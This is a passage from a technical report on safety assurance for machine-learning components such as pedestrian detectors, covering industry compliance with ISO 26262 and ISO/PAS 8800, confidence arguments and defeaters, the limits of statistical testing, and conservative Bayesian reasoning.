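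The thesis gives more direct accounts of work done late. One functional safety engineer described workplaces that put working software first and left documentation, and perhaps even the requirements, until the end. Another said it was fairly common for programmers to start before anyone had analysed the hazards, and called it reprehensible to do the analysis afterwards. An industry researcher thought it made no sense to write a safety case for each of thousands of software updates. The researcher said auditors usually understand this and accept evidence that the company is doing some of the work.

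Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld conclude that the burden of verification leads many companies to take shortcuts or even lie about compliance. The bluntest support is from the same industry researcher, who said that nobody does what ISO 26262 requires even though everybody claims to. One person's statement cannot establish how common this is. But Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld also point out that safety engineers argue for compliance as part of their job and may have described their own work too favourably, so the interviews could also understate the problem.

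ISO/PAS 8800 had made little difference to the participants' organisations. Some individuals knew the document, but the thesis found no organisation formally applying it. Many participants knew the subject only in general terms, and the interviewers gave them a short introduction. The thesis attributes the low uptake to the specification being new, since companies that invest in following it will have to adapt when the requirements change. One participant called the relationship between standards and industry a "chicken and egg thing", because a standard needs mature practice to describe and the industry looks to the standard for guidance.

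The 2026 interviews confirm the older ones most clearly on the mismatch between standards and development practice. In *Automotive safety and machine learning*, Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) used interviews to identify three adaptations that developers critically needed before they could follow ISO 26262 with machine learning. In 2021 and 2022, people told Habibullah and colleagues that existing standards were inadequate for machine learning and that the top-down approach of safety standards did not match how they worked. They named ISO/PAS 8800 among the standards then being written. That standard now exists, but people in the same industry still describe a mismatch between what standards require and how they develop software.

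The companies that Stålhane and Myklebust interviewed drew confidence from compliance. Developers of learned components cannot yet do the same, because few organisations apply the new specification. Several participants in the thesis did not regard compliance as proof of safety, and one said that making cars safe was "a different thing" from complying with ISO 26262.

### How data scientists and safety engineers judge a result

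Data scientists and safety engineers often look for different things when they decide whether to trust a result. A machine-learning engineer told Saeeda and Abraham that if a new version gets worse at something, the main requirement is that a possibly more important improvement elsewhere justifies it. A solution architect in the same study described calculating accuracy for all the scenarios and then taking the worst. Suppose developers retrain the pedestrian detector and test both versions on the same 1,000 images, with these invented results:

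| Pedestrians | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|
| 900 adults | 54 (6%) | 31 (3.4%) |
| 100 children | 6 (6%) | 14 (14%) |
| All 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 45 (4.5%) |

The machine-learning engineer's rule might allow the new version, because that version misses 23 fewer adults and only eight more children, although someone could argue that detecting children matters more. The architect's rule would reject it, since 14% is twice the limit of 7%. Both would be using the same accurate test report. An approver who reads only that the miss rate fell to 4.5% would not know that the decision depended on which rule the developers had used.

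Safety engineers tend to begin with what could go wrong. One participant in the group interviews described setting a safety goal, analysing which faults in a function could violate it, and adding mechanisms to prevent them. For the detector, this would mean first asking what happens when the car fails to detect a child, and only then looking at a score. A good score then matters only as evidence that a particular hazard is under control. The functional safety engineers in the thesis also thought the order of the work and review by someone else were important.

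People who work mainly with data tend to start with results. They check performance on particular classes, such as pedestrians, and use the model's estimated uncertainty to find gaps in the training data. They trust a result more as it holds up across more scenarios and new data. This method can uncover hazards that no analyst thought of, such as the detector's weakness with children in the example.

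If safety engineers fix the requirement before seeing any results, developers can't quietly adjust it to whatever the system achieves. But the requirement will probably omit some of the ways a network fails. A team could combine the two approaches by letting test results change the requirements, and then testing the revised system on data that played no part in the change.

That requires the two groups to work closely together, which some of them find hard. One participant told Habibullah and colleagues about a clash between control engineers, who want to test in a real vehicle, and software companies, which start with the data. Habibullah and colleagues believe the gap between requirements engineering and machine learning comes partly from training, because data scientists without a background in software engineering often build the learned components. Another participant said many engineers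 who are not safety experts struggle to see what the safety standard means for their daily work.

These contrasts come from scattered remarks, and job titles are an imperfect guide to who holds which view. Habibullah and colleagues gave participants random identifiers to protect their anonymity, so a reader cannot tell which remarks came from safety specialists. None of the studies compared data scientists' and safety engineers' verdicts on the same test report. The interviews show that the two groups give different reasons for trusting a result, but not how often those reasons would lead them to different decisions about the same car.

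## How can confidence be argued in words?

A data scientist and a safety engineer may trust the same test report for different reasons, and they can compare those reasons only after writing them down. Safety researchers have developed several ways to do this without assigning probabilities. In some, the author explains why each part of a safety argument deserves belief. In others, the author starts with reasons to doubt the argument and records whether and how each was resolved.

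### Attaching reasons to a link

Safety cases have often mixed the two kinds of material. One branch of a diagram may cite a detector's test results, the testers' qualifications and the procedure for tracking software versions, all to show that the detector is safe. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed separating the two kinds. It criticises the habit of including anything that might bear on safety, sometimes "just in case", until the argument is so large that readers overlook its weaknesses.

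Under this proposal, the main argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards. The reasons to believe those claims go into a confidence argument, which the safety argument's author attaches at assurance claim points. Each point marks an assertion the author makes by drawing a link, such as that a list of hazards is the right one.

For each assertion, the author has to convince a sceptical reader that there are good grounds for it, that the author has looked for gaps in knowledge about it, and that the remaining gaps are acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap an assurance deficit. An author can defend a remaining gap by arguing that evidence against the assertion is unlikely to exist, or that the rest of the safety argument hardly depends on the assertion.

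The author argues separately that the evidence is trustworthy and that it is appropriate for the claim. For example, a flawless report of tests on the wrong kind of road is trustworthy but not appropriate. Trustworthiness is generally easier to argue, so an author who treated the two together might neglect appropriateness.

The method can produce a lot of text. In an insulin pump example, Hawkins and colleagues consider whether a word processor might have corrupted the design document. They answer that nobody has reported such faults and that tests of the finished pump would reveal an incorrect document. For large cases, they let authors limit confidence arguments to the assertions that matter most to reducing risk. Their evidence that the separation makes arguments clearer and shorter is their own preliminary experience.

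### The York patterns for learned components

*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, applies claim points to learned components. Its patterns are argument templates with blanks for system-specific details. The top claim is that the model satisfies its safety requirements in a defined operating context. There are six claim points around this claim, one each for the requirements, the operating environment, the model, the development data, the test data and the test results.

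The confidence argument at a claim point lists the qualities that the item should have, then explains what the developers did to achieve each one and what evidence shows that they succeeded. The requirements, for example, should preserve the intent of the requirements for the whole system. The other lists include these qualities:

| Item | Qualities to argue for | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
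| Data | Relevant, complete, balanced, accurate | Enough training images show pedestrians with bicycles, who have caused failures before |
| Model | Performs well, robust, interpretable | Accuracy is at least 98% with a scratch of up to 1 mm on the lens |
| Test results | Comprehensive, relevant to the context, comprehensible | A small change to an input does not change the output |

Such a list is of limited help, as the bicycle example shows. The developers know to look for bicycles because these have already caused failures, but nothing in the template would have prompted a check for wheelchair users. Their evidence is an analysis showing that bicycles are not under-represented, and somebody still has to decide how many images would be enough.

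AMLAS, the York process that SMIRK's developers followed, builds these ideas into six stages, from defining the component's role to putting it into the system. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the process for a stop-sign detector. The detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The developers translate all three limits into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false alarms and the accuracy of the boxes drawn around signs, so a detector that misses too many signs might still reach 0.90 by doing well on the rest. The developers therefore have to show that a score of 0.90 guarantees that the detector meets each of the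 original limits.

The car is meant for British roads, but the images in the dataset come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that Britain doesn't use. The dataset also has too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds artificial rain to make up the number. Anyone arguing for confidence in the network would have to explain why, if it copes with artificial rain, it should also cope with real rain.

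Paterson and colleagues leave most confidence arguments out of their diagrams to keep the patterns clear. They say only that it may be appropriate to write one for items such as the description of the operating environment. A team that only filled in the blanks in the patterns could therefore produce a safety case that looks complete but never argues that its description of the road covers everyone who uses it. For a learned component, that is one of the arguments an assessor most needs to see.

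### A confidence argument for SMIRK's test set

Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, use three claims about test data, which come from the statistical ideal of a random sample. The developers must not have used the data before, the inputs must represent the component's intended use, and the labels must be correct. Suppose an author has to defend SMIRK's test images as evidence that the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. A short confidence argument might look like this:

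| Claim about the test images | Reason to believe it | Doubt left |
|---|---|---|
| The detector has never met them | The three human figures do not appear in the training data | The same simulator produced both sets of images |
| They represent the operational design domain | The log shows rural roads in clear daylight, as the domain requires | Three figures cannot stand for all pedestrians |
| Their labels are correct | The simulator knows where it placed each pedestrian | The script that converts labels into boxes may shift them |

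The author must now address each doubt. An engineer can check the script by drawing the boxes over a few hundred randomly chosen images and looking at them. This check is worth doing early because a bug would undermine both the data claim and the performance claim. Hawkins and colleagues advise authors to look for weaknesses that several lines of argument share. Jöckel and colleagues describe a tool for a similar check. It flags labels that are probably wrong so that people can review and correct them.

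The doubt about the simulator is acceptable for SMIRK because it only drives in that simulator, but it would be serious in a safety case for a real car.

The author can't dismiss the doubt about the three figures in either of the permitted ways, because the detector quite likely does worse on some other kind of pedestrian and the performance claim depends directly on how well it detects them. Hawkins and colleagues list four possible responses: changing the system's design, restricting its use, changing the safety argument, or gathering more evidence. The developers could add a second sensor or allow the car only on a site where everybody wears the same protective clothing. They could also find an independent source of evidence or test with many more figures. Otherwise the author has to limit the claim to pedestrians who resemble the three in the test set, and that claim would be honest but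 of little use to an approver.

### Counter-evidence from inside a network

*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to apply claim points to a neural network's test results. It calls for arguments that the test data could expose the faults that matter, that the data represents the conditions of use, that the measured score tracks real performance, and that the results extend to the whole domain, including situations whose dangers nobody has identified.

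The first two of these claims can conflict. A test set full of fog and half-hidden people will expose more faults than ordinary traffic, but it will not represent ordinary traffic. AMLAS has this problem because its final test data deliberately includes an unusual number of hard cases, so the miss rate on that data does not estimate the miss rate on the road. An author who needs both claims would do better to use two test sets and argue for each separately.

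Burton and colleagues then looked for evidence against their own argument. They took as their example the requirement that a detector find pedestrians who are partly hidden, for instance behind a pushchair. The usual evidence would be good results on a test set that includes some partly hidden people. They trained a small network on photographs of city streets and identified feature maps, the network's internal responses to patterns in an image, that reacted mainly to the lower half of a pedestrian. They then covered the lower half of the detected pedestrians in 383 test images from Munich. The ten feature maps they list had been active for 80% to 85% of pedestrians before the covering and were active for only 5% to 25% after it.

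An ordinary count of missed pedestrians and false alarms would not have revealed this sensitivity to the lower body. Burton and colleagues therefore reconsidered how well the test set could detect faults related to hidden body parts. Their results show how the feature maps responded, but not how many of the covered pedestrians the detector missed. The experiment is thus better evidence of a gap in the tests than of a fault in the detector. It is still useful in a confidence argument, because it gives testers a reason to include many more pedestrians whose legs are hidden.

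### Arguing by removing doubts

Eliminative argumentation makes this search for counter-evidence the basis of the argument. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who held in 1620 that a general rule gains support by holding up in varied circumstances, and that collecting examples in its favour is not enough. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein applied it to assurance cases in *Eliminative Induction*. They argue that a successful test increases confidence only if somebody can say which doubt it removes.

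A defeater can be rebutting, undermining or undercutting. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a second test in which the detector misses 10% of pedestrians. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a suspicion that the testers ran the wrong version. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the reasoning, such as the shortage of human figures in SMIRK's test set, and it can succeed even when the evidence is perfect.

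To find defeaters of this last kind, the author writes out the rule behind each step of the argument. For the detector, the rule might be "If the detector misses at most 7% of the pedestrians in the test set, it misses at most 7% on the road." In a GSN diagram, an arrow merely implies this rule. Once the rule is written out, a reviewer can easily think of conditions under which it would fail.

The writer of the argument answers each defeater with evidence or further reasoning, then looks for defeaters of that answer. Goodenough and colleagues demonstrate this with the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. Experts found no ambiguities in the design, and logs showed no mistakes by users. But the experts might have reviewed an old design or done a poor review. The logs might be inaccurate, the trials too few, or the users or conditions untypical. Goodenough and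 colleagues treat the first four doubts as eliminated. The doubts about users and conditions remain in the diagram as residual doubts, and somebody has to decide whether they deserve more work.

Hawkins, who introduced claim points with his colleagues, has since put more emphasis on also looking for ways a system may not be safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a method in which safety case authors do this to counter confirmation bias. He expects a better process to improve safety cases more than new notations or tools would.

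### Why nine out of ten need not beat four out of five

Goodenough and colleagues summarise the keypad argument as 4|6, read as "four out of six", meaning that people raised six doubts and eliminated four. They call this a Baconian probability, but it is neither a fraction nor the chance that the claim is true. They consider the two remaining doubts more informative than the total.

Comparing such counts can be misleading. Suppose two assessors examine the test reports for two detectors. Both consider whether the testers used the wrong software version, whether the images had appeared in training, whether the labels are wrong, whether some kinds of pedestrian are missing, and whether a random memory error corrupted the report. The first assessor treats these as five doubts and eliminates all but the memory error, for a count of 4|5. The second splits the doubt about labels into six, one for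 each type of labelling mistake, and eliminates all ten resulting doubts except the one about missing pedestrians, for a count of 9|10.

The second case is much weaker than the first, even though its count looks better. A missing kind of pedestrian could make its performance claim false, whereas the memory error in the first case is extremely unlikely to change a test report unnoticed. Counting only the remaining doubts does not help either, since each case has one.

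Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, traces the problem to a change in what the numbers mean. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who formalised Bacon's idea, used them as ranks. In his method, scientists in a field agree on a series of tests, ordered by how likely each is to expose a false theory. Each test also repeats the conditions of all the earlier ones, so a theory that passes the fourth has survived more than one that passes only the first three. Assurance researchers kept the notation but dropped the fixed order, so eliminating four doubts may justify less confidence than eliminating three.

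The count also depends on the analyst's habits. Graydon cites an example in which the same incomplete testing of a program gives 1|2 or 3|4, depending on how the analyst divides up the code. He accepts that the counts might still be useful if most doubts in real cases were about equally important, but in 2016 he knew of no study that had checked this. His objection does not affect the list of doubts, which an assessor can read without counting them.

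### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 gives defeaters a smaller role. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) judges a case from three perspectives. The positive perspective covers how well the evidence and reasoning support the top claim, the negative covers doubts and what became of them, and the residual covers doubts that nobody could remove. Rushby further divides the positive perspective into logical soundness and a probabilistic assessment, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* later tried out.

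The logical standard is that each step should come close to a proof and the whole case should justify "indefeasible confidence". This means that people are confident in the top claim and also confident that no overlooked or unresolved doubt would change their minds. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* how authors and reviewers handle doubts under this standard.

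A doubt may begin as a vague note that something seems wrong. Somebody then investigates and either dismisses the doubt or turns it into a specific defeater with its own small argument. Until this work is finished, the software marks the disputed claim, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported. One open doubt about SMIRK's human figures would therefore leave both the performance claim and the top claim unsupported.

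If the investigation confirms the defeater, the authors have to change the argument, and perhaps the system too. If it refutes the defeater, they can keep the defeater as a comment for later readers. A refutation has to address the reasons behind the doubt. For example, if the doubt is that the labels are wrong, inspecting the boxes might resolve it, but simply asserting that the labels are right would not.

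Authors may also accept a confirmed defeater as a residual risk if they can justify judging it insignificant. The software then stops counting it against the case. This is reasonable for a stray memory error, but a team under pressure could give the shortage of human figures the same label, and the diagram would then show the top claim as supported. An assessor should therefore read the list of residual risks before the overall result.

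The software also treats every piece of evidence and every reasoning step as sound unless somebody attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to a box that reviewers tick, because a defeater records why something is wrong. But an unexamined step looks the same as one that passed a careful review, so an organisation using the method would need a separate record of who checked what.

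### Does an answered doubt add confidence?

Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, describes confidence as the "absence of doubt", which grows as people eliminate doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues argue instead that refuting a defeater cancels the doubt it raised and leaves the original case "unscathed", so confidence returns to its earlier level.

The second account fits false alarms better. If a reviewer wonders whether the test report is for the wrong version, and the version number on its first page shows that it isn't, the case is no stronger than it was before the reviewer asked. Otherwise authors could strengthen any argument by inventing silly doubts and dismissing them.

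But some investigations produce information that nobody had before. Suppose the testers respond to the doubt about three human figures by adding 200 others, including wheelchair users, and the detector still misses fewer than 7%. An assessor then has good reason to be more confident than before anyone raised the doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues could accept this by treating the new result as positive evidence. The two sides would then disagree mostly about how to classify the evidence, except where someone uses the number of answered doubts to measure confidence. The objection from silly doubts is decisive against that measure.

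If several experts who did not build the detector spend a month looking for serious doubts and find none, that is some evidence that few exist. The strength of this evidence depends on who searched and how hard, which the diagram does not record.

None of these methods has a firm rule for when to stop searching. Hawkins and colleagues say that the effort spent on a gap should reflect the risk it creates, which an expert has to judge. Goodenough and colleagues stop when further doubts no longer seem credible. Bloomfield and colleagues compare searching for defeaters to searching for hazards in a system, but leave search methods to a separate document. For a learned component, stopping when nothing more seems credible is particularly risky, because developers who had never thought of wheelchair users would stop too early and feel quite sure they had finished.

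### Language models that raise doubts and review arguments

Asking a language model for doubts that the argument's writers have missed can extend the search. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports two evaluations of a method that does this. In one, three reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters. In the other, eight practitioners used the method while developing assurance cases.

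Practitioners added about 32% of the defeaters the model generated to their cases. About 52% of them stated concretely what the doubt was, where in the argument it applied and why it mattered. Only about 5% contained invented or irrelevant material that nobody could repair. In the practitioners' trial, about 23% of defeaters came only from people and about 30% only from the model. The practitioners found the method especially useful as a check after making their own first attempt.

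Viger argues that this is a fairly safe use of language models, because an invented defeater creates false doubt instead of false confidence. This is true of any single defeater, which an engineer can read and reject, but a long list of answered doubts could still make an approver think the search was thorough. The trial also did not show how many serious doubts both the people and the model missed. Employees of Critical Systems Labs, including Diemert, worked on the research, and the company has since built the method into its assurance software.

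Reviewing a whole argument is a larger task. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, note that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, used the rules to write instructions for four language models, and had the models review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models found and described some real problems, but they also invented some, and some of their comments were too general to help an author. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to refine the reviews.

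Much stronger models have replaced all four, so these results are a poor guide to what a model could do now. The scoring is a more lasting limitation. The researchers rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and a review could do well on all three while missing the one flaw that makes a system dangerous. A better test would be to plant known flaws in several safety cases, such as the omission of one kind of pedestrian, and count how many the experts find with and without a model's help.

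## How much confidence can test results support?

A reviewer can write "the detector has not had enough tests" as a defeater, but answering it takes a number. The earlier calculation, in which 42 successes in a row supported a 7% limit at the 95% confidence level, works for any limit p. If a component's real probability of failure per trial were p or more, the chance of n trials without a failure would be at most (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, and this has to be no more than 5%:

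(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The short form works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

| Claimed limit on failures | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 7% of trials | 42 |
| 1% of trials | 299 |
| One in 10,000 trials | About 30,000 |
| One in a billion per hour | About three billion hours, or 340,000 years |

A single failure raises the required number of trials to about 4.7/p, where p is the target failure rate. For a target of one in 10,000, that is roughly 47,000 trials in total.

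Even a modest limit can be hard to test. Testing the driverless train's 1% limit would take 299 successful encounters with obstacles, which are so rare on a real line that testers have to stage or simulate them.

### Very rare failures

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours isn't excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

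Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot confirm the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. If a system fails on average once in a billion ten-hour missions, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

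Even if developers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, reaching the target can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated data from an earlier experiment, in which removing bugs had reduced one program's failure probability from 98% per input to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Developers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, but the versions may fail on the same inputs. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

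Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by examining how well a long run without failures predicts future reliability. For an observer with no other knowledge of the system, the chance that it survives another t hours after t<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure is t<sub>0</sub>/(t<sub>0</sub> + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is only 10%. Anyone who expects a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must have been nearly as confident of them before the test.

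People have often cited this work as proof that testing can never support a claimed failure probability below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that they set no such limit, because it depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do. Some engineers, they report, think that demanding probabilities for design faults only encourages self-deception. Others argue that, since nobody can demonstrate a probability as low as one in a billion, certifiers may rely on good development practice without a number. Littlewood and Strigini reject both views, because deciding which practices give better assurance requires asking how often approved systems later fail, which is a question about probability.

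### What the formula takes for granted

The 3/p rule holds only if the trials are independent, the inputs represent real use, the labels are correct and the component stays the same. All of these conditions can easily fail for a learned component.

The independence assumption usually fails because testers count each image as a separate trial. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 30,000 in 50 minutes. If those images show 300 pedestrians, and the detector finds each of them throughout, the testers have closer to 300 independent trials than 30,000. The results then support an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate, a hundred times higher than one in 10,000. Even 300 may be too high a count if all the pedestrians crossed the same street on the same sunny morning.

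Test inputs are rarely a random sample of real use. Developers tend to collect similar amounts of data for each category so that the model learns all of them, but some categories appear on roads far more often than others. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, and even nightfall can be a change of environment for a detector.

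Testers also need the right answer for every input, which software engineers call the oracle problem. Butler and Finelli noted that checking answers can take much longer than running the program. For images, people usually supply the answers, and they may overlook the same things as the model. Suppose annotators miss one pedestrian in 1,000, mostly people in dark clothing whom the detector misses too. The detector could then find all 30,000 labelled pedestrians while both it and the annotators missed about 30 others. Its real miss rate would be about one in 1,000, ten times the limit the test appears to support.

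Developers keep retraining the model, so test results from an earlier version may not apply to the current one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make ordinary software, so only a long run without failures can justify confidence in the repaired version. A programmer who changes one line can argue that the rest of the program works as before, but that argument is much harder to make after retraining, which may alter every weight in a network. A cautious assessor would therefore count only failure-free operation since the latest retraining.

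### Weighting results by use

An operational profile describes how often a system receives each kind of input in real use. Testers can use it to correct for a test set whose mix of inputs differs from real use. They estimate the failure rate for each kind of input, multiply it by that kind's share of real use, and add up the results.

Suppose developers extend the pedestrian detector's operational design domain to include night, and get these invented results:

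| Condition | Pedestrians tested | Missed | Share of test | Share of real encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 950 | 38 (4%) | 95% | 70% |
| Night | 50 | 15 (30%) | 5% | 30% |
| Both | 1,000 | 53 (5.3%) | 100% | 100% |

Average recall on the test set is 94.7%, which means a miss rate of 5.3%, below the 7% limit. But with 30% of real use at night, the miss rate would be 0.70 × 4% + 0.30 × 30% = 11.8%, which exceeds the limit. The 30% miss rate at night is also imprecise, since 15 misses in 50 trials are compatible with a real rate from about 18% to 45%.

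Each condition still needs to be checked separately, even when the average is weighted correctly. If only 5% of real encounters happened at night, the correct average miss rate would be 5.3%, but the detector would still miss nearly a third of people at night.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, turn this into a method for tracking a learned component's performance. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate estimate for each. When the car's situation is uncertain, they split the evidence by probability, so a failure with an 80% chance of having happened in rain counts as 0.8 of a failure for rain and 0.2 for dry weather.

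They first simulated eight situations whose failure rates they had chosen themselves, and after 5,000 cycles the estimates had come close to the true rates. This confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. They then ran YOLOv12, a widely used type of object detector, on 10,000 photographs from the BDD100K driving dataset. These are some of the results for people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall |
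|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The estimate for fog is (5 + 1)/(22 + 2), because each situation starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A very pessimistic or optimistic starting assumption moved it to 22% or 28%, but hardly changed the estimate for clear days. Weighting all the situations by how often they occurred gave 65.3% again, with about 21 times as much uncertainty as the pooled figure. (Herd and colleagues record each estimate as a subjective opinion, which sets aside part of its weight as uncertainty.)

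The 22 people in the foggy result may provide less evidence of a weakness than their number suggests, because people in the same photograph share its fog and light. If the 22 were independent cases, the result would be strong evidence, since a detector with 65% recall would find five or fewer of them less than once in 10,000 attempts.

Defining situations more narrowly reveals more weaknesses but leaves less data for each situation. Ten features with three possible values each would produce 59,049 situations, and showing a failure rate below 1% in all of them would take nearly 18 million failure-free trials. Broader situations can hide clusters of failures, such as those involving people in dark clothing at night. Herd and colleagues also warn that their method never discounts old evidence and can't cover a situation nobody has defined.

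Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, avoid naming situations by dividing up the space of possible inputs. They want the probability that a classifier gets a random input wrong. They split the inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell should have the same true label, and use data from operation to estimate how often inputs fall into each cell. They then give the classifier random inputs from inside the cell and count its errors. The overall probability of error is

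λ = Σ Op<sub>i</sub> λ<sub>i</sub>

where Op<sub>i</sub> is the share of real inputs that fall into cell i and λ<sub>i</sub> is the error rate there. This adds something that an ordinary test lacks, because it checks how the classifier behaves around each known input as well as on it.

In an artificial problem with 62,500 cells, the average error rate was 0.30% when every cell counted equally and 0.49% when cells were weighted by use. The weighted rate was higher because errors were concentrated near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also common. Both estimates were below the classifier's 1.8% error rate on ordinary test points. The gap was wider in a second artificial problem, where the weighted estimate was 0.83% and the test error was 8.0%.

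Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifiers' robustness to small changes. Another possible cause is that, in cells with no data, they take the classifier's most frequent answer as the truth, so a cell where the classifier is consistently wrong counts as almost perfect. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs worse than chance in some regions. An assessor who saw 8.0% on labelled data would have good reason not to rely on the 0.83% figure.

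The reported precision may also be overstated. For the first problem, Dong and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.4899% at the 97.5% confidence level, barely above the estimate. Their formula gives this bound only if the figures they list as variances are really standard deviations. If the figures are variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.

Images have far too many cells to examine them all, so Dong and colleagues compress the data and test a random sample of small regions. They applied the method to standard image collections, a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, and a real wheeled robot that looked for traffic signs. On one collection, CIFAR-10, adversarial training (training on deliberately altered inputs) lowered the estimated probability of error even though it raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3%. On the robot, adversarial training cut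 the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can make a component less reliable overall.

The method depends on seven assumptions, including that the data represents real use and that the estimates for different cells are independent. Dong and colleagues admit that independence is hard to justify in practice, but doubt that any equally rigorous method relies on weaker assumptions. The results are most useful for comparing versions of a model and finding where it is fragile, because the absolute probabilities can be no more accurate than the labels in the empty cells.

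### Starting from a partial belief

Assessors usually know something about a system before they see its test results, and Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge. It ordinarily requires a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people can defend a belief that detailed, but an assessor may be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 80% sure that the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands", where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act.

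Conservative Bayesian inference starts only from the prior belief that the assessor can support with evidence. Many prior distributions are consistent with that belief, and the assessor uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion. If the assessor instead chose a distribution for convenience, some of the final confidence would come from its shape, for which there is no evidence.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show what this means for a new system. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that it fails at most once in a billion demands, and certain that it fails at most once in 1,000. The worst distribution puts 99% of the probability on the first rate and 1% on the second. The probability of failure at the next demand is then at most

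0.99 × 10<sup>−9</sup> + 0.01 × 10<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−5</sup>

which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Evidence for an even lower failure rate would not help unless it also reduced that doubt.

The bound improves as the system operates without failing, and the worst distribution changes with it. Take the assessor who is 80% sure of one failure in 100,000, and suppose the system has passed 1,000 demands. The result depends on how bad the system is if the claim is wrong:

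| Failure rate if the claim is wrong | Chance of passing 1,000 demands | Probability of failure at the next demand |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 90% | 27 in a million |
| One in 1,000 | 37% | 94 in a million |
| One in 100 | 0.004% | 10 in a million |

A system that failed once in 100 demands would almost certainly have failed during testing, and one that fails once in 10,000 does less harm. The worst failure rate lies between these, close to one divided by the number of demands passed. Using this rate gives a bound of about one in 10,000 on the chance of failure on the next demand. Someone with no prior belief, who put that chance at 1/(n + 2) after n successes, would need about 10,000 demands to reach the same bound. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) provides the mathematics and reports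 the one-in-10,000 figure.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the worst distribution for one question may be too optimistic for another. An assessor who wants the chance that a system will survive its next 10,000 demands therefore has to repeat the analysis for that question.

A strong prior belief can greatly increase the value of testing. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an assessor who is already 95% confident that a system contains no critical faults. After n hours without a failure, this assessor can expect about 10n more failure-free hours, whereas Littlewood and Strigini's uninformed observer would give only even odds of another n.

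Probably no one could justify such a belief about a learned component. A pedestrian detector that misses 6% of people plainly has faults, so the prior belief would have to be about how often it fails. Careful development alone cannot justify much confidence in a low failure rate either. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all of its n past projects. If nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes still leave an 8% chance of failure. Dong and colleagues suggest that their estimates could supply the prior belief, but an assessor who used them would have to accept all seven of their assumptions.

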